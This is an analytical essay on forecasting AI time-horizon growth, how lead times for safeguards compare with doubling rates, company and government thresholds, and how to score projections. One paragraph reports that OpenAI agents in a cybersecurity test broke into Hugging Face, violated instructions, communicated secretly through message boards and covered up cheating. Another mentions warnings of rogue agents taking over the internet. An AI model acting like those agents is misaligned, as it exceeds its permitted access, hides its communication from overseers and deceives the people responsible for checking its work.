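Erdil objects to the 20%, because it describes the language models of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to the 23%, the share that organisations would find worth automating. The gain depends on the product of the two shares, so each side can be right about its own share and still get the total wrong. If future systems could help with 60% of tasks but the share worth automating stayed at 23%, the gain would rise only to 2.4%. If that share also rose to 80%, the gain would be 8.4%.

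Erdil chose his examples of failed extrapolation after the fact, and his alternative isn't very precise. He assumes that matching the human brain requires finding a good enough learning algorithm, and that the search could take anywhere from the computation researchers have already used, at most about 10^30 operations, to the 10^45 that evolution could have used. If the requirement is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the real figure should be significantly higher than 10% because companies can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. So someone who rejects simple extrapolation can still assign a modest probability to human-level AI by 2030.

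Extrapolation has recently been too cautious even in software, where it should work best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering over the whole of 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

The dispute matters most to planners when they choose which evidence to wait for. Unemployment from AI can come only after every step in the chain that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so governments have some chance of seeing it develop. A new ability to attack computer networks can cause harm as soon as an attacker gets it, so planners have to base their preparations on the capability itself.

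### Lead times when capability doubles in months

Suppose that AI systems become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 167 hours, a working month. If a safeguard takes a year to prepare, work on it has to start by the time the horizon reaches about 1/3 of that level if the horizon doubles every seven months, 1/8 if it doubles every four months, and 1/17 if it doubles every 89 days. The table gives the longest horizon at which preparation can still begin in time.

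| Doubling time | Preparation takes 3 months | Preparation takes 1 year | Preparation takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 124 hours | 51 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 99 hours | 21 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 89 days | 82 hours | 10 hours | 34 minutes |

The longest measured horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and reportedly about 40 hours in September, a doubling time of four months. At that rate it passed 21 hours in mid-May, and a safeguard that takes a year would come too late unless work on it had begun by then. If growth slows to one doubling every seven months from September, the deadline for starting that safeguard moves to mid-November. A safeguard that takes only three months leaves time to spare in either case.

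Governments often need two years to set up a programme. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, assumes that the institutions needed to oversee transformative AI will take years to build, and concludes that society can't wait until the capability exists to start building them. Sarma and colleagues make the same argument about unemployment insurance and retraining, which would need years of legislation and administration before they could absorb a sudden loss of jobs. At a doubling time of 89 days, a two-year programme would have had to start when AI systems had horizons of about half an hour, which few people would have found alarming. AI systems had passed that level by early 2025.

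Delays in measurement count as part of the lead time. If a company tests its systems every six months, they can cross a threshold just after one round of tests, and the company won't find out until the next. With a doubling time of four months and a year of preparation, that delay lowers the level at which preparation must start from 1/8 of the dangerous level to 1/23. Monthly tests would lower it only to about 1/10. If a developer's best unreleased system is several months ahead of anything outsiders can test, they need to allow for those months too.

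### When nobody knows the dangerous level

The 167 hours in the table are an assumption, and a planner who doubts it can spread the probability over a range of levels, as Erdil does with computation. Suppose harm begins between the reported horizon of 40 hours and a working year of about 2,000 hours, a range of 5.6 doublings, and is equally likely to begin during each doubling. If work on a safeguard starts today, the chance that harm begins before it is ready is the number of doublings during the preparation divided by 5.6.

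| Doubling time | Too late with 1 year of preparation | Too late with 3 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 8% |
| 4 months | 53% | 13% |
| 89 days | 73% | 18% |

Cutting preparation time from a year to three months helps more than learning the true growth rate would. Planners can therefore make progress without settling what level of capability is dangerous, for example by agreeing in advance on who may order a system to be shut down.

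Under the same assumption, every doubling time that passes before work begins adds about 18 percentage points to the chance of being too late. If there is also an even chance that no horizon in this range is dangerous, each doubling adds about 9 points. For a safeguard that would prevent harm worth twenty times its cost, waiting four months loses about 1.8 times that cost on average, so it is better to start at once. For one that would prevent harm worth only three times its cost, the average loss is about a quarter of the cost, and waiting may be reasonable if better evidence is coming.

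A planner can also replace the time horizon with a measure closer to the harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two sceptics of environmental alarm, argues that people should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe instead of debating its overall probability. It sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. If the danger is an attack on hospital computers, testers can measure whether an AI system can break into such computers, and hospitals can fix the weaknesses the testers find. The tests provide a better threshold and the fixes are a useful precaution, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

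### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies have tried to build such margins into written policies. Most of these policies contain what Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), called if-then commitments. These say that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they aren't ready. A company can make such a commitment without believing that the capability will arrive soon. But if it starts work on the safeguards only when the capability appears, it will have to delay the model until that work is finished.

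To avoid that, companies test often and look for weaker versions of the capability. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. In 2024, Anthropic extended the three-month interval to six to avoid rushed, poor-quality testing. That reason is sensible, but if capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A test interval fixed in months protects less as growth speeds up, so the warning level has to be lower to compensate.

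Another kind of margin is precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as having passed a threshold because it can't rule out that it has. Anthropic did so in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI did the same for cyberattacks, classifying GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Precautionary classification has the same effect as lowering the threshold by the amount of uncertainty in the tests. It also imposes safeguards on some models that don't need them, which can lock out people who use AI to defend networks.

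The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could open new routes, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed this and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

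That was 208 days after the first High classification and 25 days after the public warning. In those seven months, the longest time horizon grew a little more than threefold. Cyberattacks and METR's tasks differ, but if ability at both grew at similar rates, a model at High had about 1/3 of the ability of one at Critical. Work on a safeguard that takes a year to build would have had to start when models had 1/8 of that ability. So waiting for High was too late to start any protection for Critical models that takes more than seven months to build. The real gap may have been even shorter, since OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution.

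Harm also occurred before OpenAI had classified any model as Critical, the highest threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Breakthrough Journal*, the agents violated instructions, communicated secretly through message boards and covered up cheating. A framework based on model capabilities also needs a rule for incidents, such as pausing a type of test after a serious one until someone has explained it.

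The commitments have weakened in one respect. In earlier policies, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

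The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone delays the arrival of a dangerous capability by, at most, its lead over the next company. If that lead is two months and the missing safeguard takes a year, the pause gains a sixth of the time needed, and a rival that may be less careful then takes the lead. The objection is that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close and leads are short, so a promise that applies only to a company far ahead will rarely apply when it is needed.

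### What governments can prepare

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which arises because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend particular policies.

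Sarma and colleagues describe in more detail the harms of acting too early. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hamper the defensive use of AI, and discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost. The argument that too little preparation is worse than too much can also justify almost any expense if people take it to an extreme.

They suggest basing each policy on a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities before a model goes on sale, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it. This division fits the timing rule well, because the earliest action addresses the harms that can arrive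 fastest.

However, Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when systems cross them, and the right response depends on the circumstances. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *At a glance*, where they summarise one of their essays with the claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

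These are good arguments against tying a drastic measure to one number, but they don't remove the need for a deadline. If nothing is fixed in advance, people can dismiss every milestone as unimportant once AI systems reach it. Sarma and colleagues themselves propose triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. A trigger that obliges named officials to meet and publish a decision within 30 days would keep most of the benefit of committing in advance. The trigger should come early, because those 30 days use up part of the lead time.

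Emergency powers need stricter conditions because they are burdensome and hard to end. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and that a governor could use the same laws to suspend regulations or seize property because of AI. During COVID-19, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers. Cato proposes settling the rules for AI now and requiring objective, verifiable findings, so that neither public anxiety nor an AI company's warning would be enough to trigger the powers. A state that adopts this requirement needs inspectors who can verify a company's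 warning within days, or it will be unable to act in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid extraordinary intervention and invest in resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks whoever carries them out. They concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, and warn that governments that don't may have to resort to more onerous and less effective measures. They also plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early warning system. They regard reaching its thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects, which is how a planner should treat any capability test.

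### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that workers at these companies wanted the US government's help with a plan to slow AI development. Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international framework that could slow it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might be better off if all slowed down, but none can risk doing so alone.

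Company leaders then joined in. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared the same safety standards. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *For AI Governance, Hard Laws Over Hollow Words* (2026), Amodei warned that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, a safeguard that takes a year would come too late, and only a slowdown or quicker measures would help.

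A joint slowdown gains far more time than a pause by one company. Going from 40 hours to a working month takes about two doublings. If everyone slowed down enough to lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, AI systems would reach that level about eight months later, in January 2028 instead of May 2027. That delay would be useful mainly if people spent it building safeguards.

The objections concern motives and enforcement more than arithmetic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya observed that a market leader who calls for a slowdown is also calling for protection of its lead. Others suspect that the companies want relief from the enormous cost of competing. Even if these suspicions are right, the danger is no less real, but they are a reason to let outsiders verify the terms. A harder problem is that Chinese companies might stay outside any agreement, so a slowdown among American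 companies could gain no more time than their lead over the Chinese ones. In the Asianet Newsable article, a former Indian technology minister concludes that governments should speed up regulation instead of trying to slow development. In terms of the timing rule, he would shorten the lead time and leave the doubling time alone, though governments could both speed up regulation and slow development.

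American politics makes a binding slowdown in AI development unlikely soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But President Trump strongly opposes both pacing AI development and binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, including mandatory incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protections, and a reliable way to shut AI systems down. These are a small burden compared with a slowdown, and they would help officials notice a dangerous capability sooner and respond faster.

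## Revising and scoring the projection afterwards

Within weeks of a projection's publication, new data will show how accurate it has been, but its author and its critics can each choose the interpretation that suits them. A forecaster can prevent much of this by writing down, on the day of publication, what they expect to see next and what would count against the projection.

### What to write down on the day of publication

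Suppose a forecaster projects AI time horizons from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in early September 2026, using the doubling times of 89, 131 and 207 days. Their record might contain:

- **Quantity:** the 50% time horizon of the best public AI system, on METR's task suite of November 2026, counting cheating as failure.
- **Expected value for March 2027:** about 100 hours. The three doubling times give 73 to 162 hours, and a measurement error of a factor of two widens this to between 37 and 325 hours.
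- **Off trend:** two measurements in a row outside the range for their dates.
- **Checker:** a named colleague who didn't make the projection, on 1 May 2027.
- **Missing data:** if METR has published no new value by then, the check moves to September.

If growth stopped completely, the horizon would stay at 40 hours, which is inside the range for March, so the March check can't detect a stall. A stall would be detectable by September 2027, when the slowest of the three rates gives 136 hours and even half of that is well above 40.

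The rule about two measurements guards against flukes. If the range has a 95% chance of containing each value, one check in 20 will fail by luck, but two in a row will both fail only one time in 400 if their errors are independent. Measurements that use the same tasks share some of their errors, so the protection is weaker in practice.

The rule about missing data matters because METR doesn't measure every system. In May 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon. The forecaster should also save a copy of the data, since a new task suite can change old values. In January 2026, METR raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% after changing its suite.

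Such changes affect growth rates less than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times behind METR's chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The checker can therefore judge the growth rate more strictly than the level. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

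Even a clear forecast is hard to score without a written threshold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and would probably return to "a slower pace" in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in November is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. The forecast has until the end of 2027 to come true, but either ninefold or threefold growth a year could count as "slower".

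### Changing the weights after one observation

The rewritten projection for January 2020 was to be updated on 3 February. It started from 4,515 cases on 27 January, and its doubling times ranged from 1.7 to 7 days. Suppose the forecaster considers the two ends of that range equally likely, and the count on 3 February is 20,000, which is close to the real figure. Cases would then have doubled 2.15 times in a week.

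Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the likelihood, which is how probable the new observation was under that doubling time, and then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the forecaster allows an error with a standard deviation of one doubling, the normal curve gives these likelihoods:

| Doubling time | Doublings expected | Miss | Likelihood | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
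| 1.7 days | 4.12 | 1.97 | 0.057 | 50% | 22% |
| 7 days | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.207 | 50% | 78% |

The observation was 3.6 times as likely under the slow rate as under the fast one, so the odds move from 1:1 to 3.6:1 in favour of the slow rate.

This result depends heavily on the allowance for error. With a standard deviation of half a doubling, the same count would give the slow rate a weight of more than 99%. A forecaster who chooses the allowance after seeing the count can make the update as weak or as strong as they like, so the allowance belongs in the original record.

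The count also fits neither rate well, since it implies a doubling time of about 3.3 days. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the rates the forecaster listed. If the list had also included a doubling time of 3.6 days, and all three rates had started with equal probability, the 3.6-day rate would now have a probability of about 60% and the 1.7-day rate 9%. A forecaster who adds the 3.6-day rate only after seeing the count should wait for the next count before treating it as confirmed.

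### Scoring a projection that had a condition

The logarithmic score suits conditional projections because it separates the condition from the outcome. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If A is the assumption and X the outcome, then P(A and X) = P(A)·P(X | A), so

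−ln P(A and X) = −ln P(A) − ln P(X | A).

The two terms on the right score the assumption and the conditional projection separately.

A modeller gives a 25% chance that growth will continue, an 80% chance that hospitals will fill if it does, and a 5% chance that they will fill if it slows. Growth slows and the hospitals don't fill. The modeller scores −ln 0.75, or 0.29, for the assumption and −ln 0.95, or 0.05, for the outcome, a total of 0.34. The 80% forecast isn't scored because growth did not continue. A critic who treated it as an unconditional forecast would give the modeller −ln 0.20, or 1.61, which is nearly five times as bad.

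Under this rule, forecasters can avoid most bad scores by publishing only the 80% and attaching a condition that rarely holds. Keyfitz's complaint about authors who deny responsibility for what their figures imply applies here. Forecasters who want credit for their conditional projections should therefore also give the probability that the condition will hold.

Many exponential projections have a further problem. If cases keep doubling every 1.7 days, they will reach a billion by a certain date as a matter of arithmetic, so the conditional part can't fail. What can fail is the measured growth rate or the suggestion that the growth will last. To separate these, the scorer estimates the growth rate for the original period again, using the better data that arrive later, and projects forward from the same starting count. The total error is then a product:

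projected / actual = (projected / corrected projection) × (corrected projection / actual).

The first factor is the error in the growth rate. The second is the error from assuming that growth would continue.

A warning that changes people's behaviour contributes to the second factor, and measuring its share requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Dates limit how large that share can be, because a warning can't have caused a slowdown that began before any response to it could take effect. Most of the aid promised to Liberia in September 2014 came too late to explain the slowdown there. Comparing places that heeded a warning with places that didn't can also help, though they usually differ in other ways.

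When a disaster doesn't follow a warning, that alone is weak evidence about whether the warning was right. Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat was real, and that the response would have stopped a real one 80% of the time. A false alarm always ends quietly. After a quiet ending, the chance that the threat was real is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%.

Because people responded to the warning, the lack of damage has barely changed the scorer's view of whether the threat was real. If nobody had responded, it would be much stronger evidence of a false alarm, because a real threat would then have done its damage.

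### The January 2020 projection a month later

The line through the five January counts gave 1.1 billion cases for 26 February 2020. The World Health Organization's situation report for that day listed about 81,000 confirmed cases worldwide, so the projection was too high by a factor of about 13,600. Even if only one in ten infections had been confirmed, the projection would have been more than 1,000 times too high.

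The growth rate's share of this error depends on how fast the epidemic was really growing in late January. The table uses the fitted rate and three of the other estimates for Wuhan.

| True doubling time in late January | Cases by 26 February at that rate | Error from the growth rate | Error from assuming growth would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 days | 1.1 billion | none | 13,600-fold |
| 2.9 days | 5.9 million | 190-fold | 72-fold |
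| 3.6 days | 1.5 million | 760-fold | 18-fold |
| 6.4 days | 116,000 | 9,500-fold | 1.4-fold |

If the true doubling time was 3.6 days, the growth rate caused most of the projection's error, but the epidemic also slowed a great deal. If it was 6.4 days, the epidemic hardly slowed. The February total is also not perfectly comparable with the January ones, because it includes about 15,000 cases that Hubei's new case definition added in one day.

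China closed off Wuhan on 23 January, the date of the first of the five counts, so the condition that growth would continue was already doubtful when *Rationalist prepper thread* extrapolated the trend. Official warnings and restrictions probably explain much of the slowdown, but none of it can be credited to a forum post about food and masks.

The thread's reassuring estimates were also too low. One reader had started from Metaculus's median forecast of 311,000 infections. By 29 March there were more than twice as many confirmed cases, and the true number of infections was higher still. The commenter who expected "a few people" to fall ill was even further off. The author had at least mentioned a second possibility, that many people would escape infection, but gave neither one a probability, so nobody can score the author's overall view.

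Each part of the advice needs its own score, separate from the projection's. In the household example, storing food that the family would eat anyway was worth doing at only a 2% chance of a serious epidemic, so it would have been good advice even if the outbreak had ended in China.

Staying at home was a much bigger sacrifice. Outside China there were still fewer than 3,000 confirmed cases on 26 February, so a reader in most other countries who isolated in late January would have given up a month of normal life for very little protection. The advice was sensible for somebody in Wuhan. The author also recommended vitamins and light therapy to strengthen the immune system. When a commenter asked for evidence that these would work quickly, nobody in the thread supplied any.

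Following the other side's advice to "do nothing" would have done little harm to most readers outside China for several weeks. But the advice ruled out cheap purchases while the shops were still full, and it was based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

### The record of AI forecasts

The AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 missed in both directions, though most of the later ones were too low. *AI 2027* included a curve on which each doubling took less time than the last, and it put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes that August, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the result strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any system would reach eight times that length within the year. The curve did rise too fast, but Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026, so AI reached that level only months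 later than projected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR's chart already showed 3 hours 6 minutes by May. If that horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year, more than three times the forecast.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also underestimated progress, even after revising its projection. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, raising the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was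 an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

AISI could tell that the models were above the trend, but not by how much. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and the two models succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

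Newer evidence comes from a different kind of test, in which a model has to break into a simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest such test AISI had built in December 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, called the result a significant step up. It is further evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't show which doubling time was right.

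Another forecast proved too low within months. A research group had used data up to April 2026 to estimate the length of task AI systems could complete without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour, so even the lowest estimate is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

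These misses aren't independent, because two of them involve Mythos Preview and the same few companies built all the systems. Forecasts also attract more attention when a new model exceeds them than when they turn out about right. Some outcomes are too noisy to score forecasts closely. Before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, respondents to an online poll expected a horizon of 7.9 hours on average. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so the poll may have been right.

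### Ahead of schedule and behind it

The *AI 2027* team has graded its own scenario repeatedly. In February 2026, it judged that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. A later grade was about 75%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected until five months later.

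The earlier grades compare overall progress with the scenario, while the November figure compares only how much AI speeds up research, so the change between them doesn't mean that progress went from well behind schedule to well ahead of it. The November figure also depends on METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

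A revised forecast is easier to judge when the forecasters explain what changed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had switched to METR's new tasks, added new models and shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought such a programmer would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The first three reasons follow from measurements that others can check, but the fourth is a judgement that lowers the required horizon by more than one and a half doublings.

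Their dates became slightly earlier again in August, and in November all the authors forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* complains that many people who revised their views in November should have done so months earlier. Well-calibrated forecasters can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates are weak evidence that the authors were revising too slowly, but three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, and the revision before those three had moved the dates later.

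A single surprise can justify a large revision. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to acceleration like that in the METR report. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% weight to a model that implies 4%, and 10% to a rival that implies 40%. After the acceleration, the rival's weight rises to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%.

That calculation treats the acceleration as certain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. If the actual speed-up was 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt's forecast was correct.

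Naam reaches the opposite verdict on *AI 2027* by using tasks from real work. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that the original scenario overestimated these task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He acknowledges that *AI 2027* used METR's scale and had warned that real work might differ. Reviewers should therefore score the forecast on METR's scale, but anyone who used it to predict real research also needs Naam's comparison.

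The verdict also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates are very rough because each curve is fitted to two points, but they suggest how Naam can find slow growth at 80% even though OpenAI's 50% horizon was growing almost as fast as METR's trend.

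### Whether LessWrong saw the pandemic coming

LessWrong users have often congratulated their community on recognising the COVID-19 pandemic early. In December 2025, a critic checked this claim against the dates of the forum's posts and concluded that it was a myth. The earliest relevant post the critic found, *Rationalist prepper thread*, was cautious in tone. The next post with the forum's COVID-19 tag appeared on 5 February 2020, three days after *The New York Times* reported that many experts thought a pandemic likely.

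LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February. By then, the CDC had warned Americans of severe disruption to everyday life, San Francisco had declared an emergency, and Canada's health minister had advised people to store food and medicine. The critic concluded that following the health authorities would have worked at least as well as reading the forum.

Defenders replied that the forum's users were unusual in acting on a small probability, even if they weren't the first to mention a pandemic. One user had made a 700% profit by betting on the danger in February. Another remembered preparing weeks before friends and colleagues, who found the warnings strange. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, later said that an essay circulated on the forum had influenced him. These replies support the more modest claim that LessWrong users took the danger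 more seriously than most of the public, but they don't show that the users were ahead of virologists or health agencies. The critic pointed out that millions of people who had never read the forum were worried just as early.

The January thread doesn't fully fit either story. Its author warned of the danger, but several replies dismissed it or saw no need for extra preparation. Anyone who cites the post as evidence of the forum's foresight should also count those replies.

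People tend to remember a record of warnings as better than it was, because false alarms leave little to remember, while after a disaster people look up who predicted it. Suppose a community issues 40 warnings in ten years and 2 come true. If people remember both correct warnings but only 3 of the 38 false alarms, the community seems to have been right 40% of the time (2 out of 5), when the real rate was 5%.

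Large groups add a second distortion, because some members will be right by chance. If 1,000 people each warn about one threat in 20, chosen at random, about 50 of them will have warned about whichever threat turns out to be real. Each can point to a dated post. To test whether any of them has skill, we would need to list every warning that person published before its outcome was known, with the probabilities they gave, and check whether they did better than someone who simply repeated the CDC's warnings.
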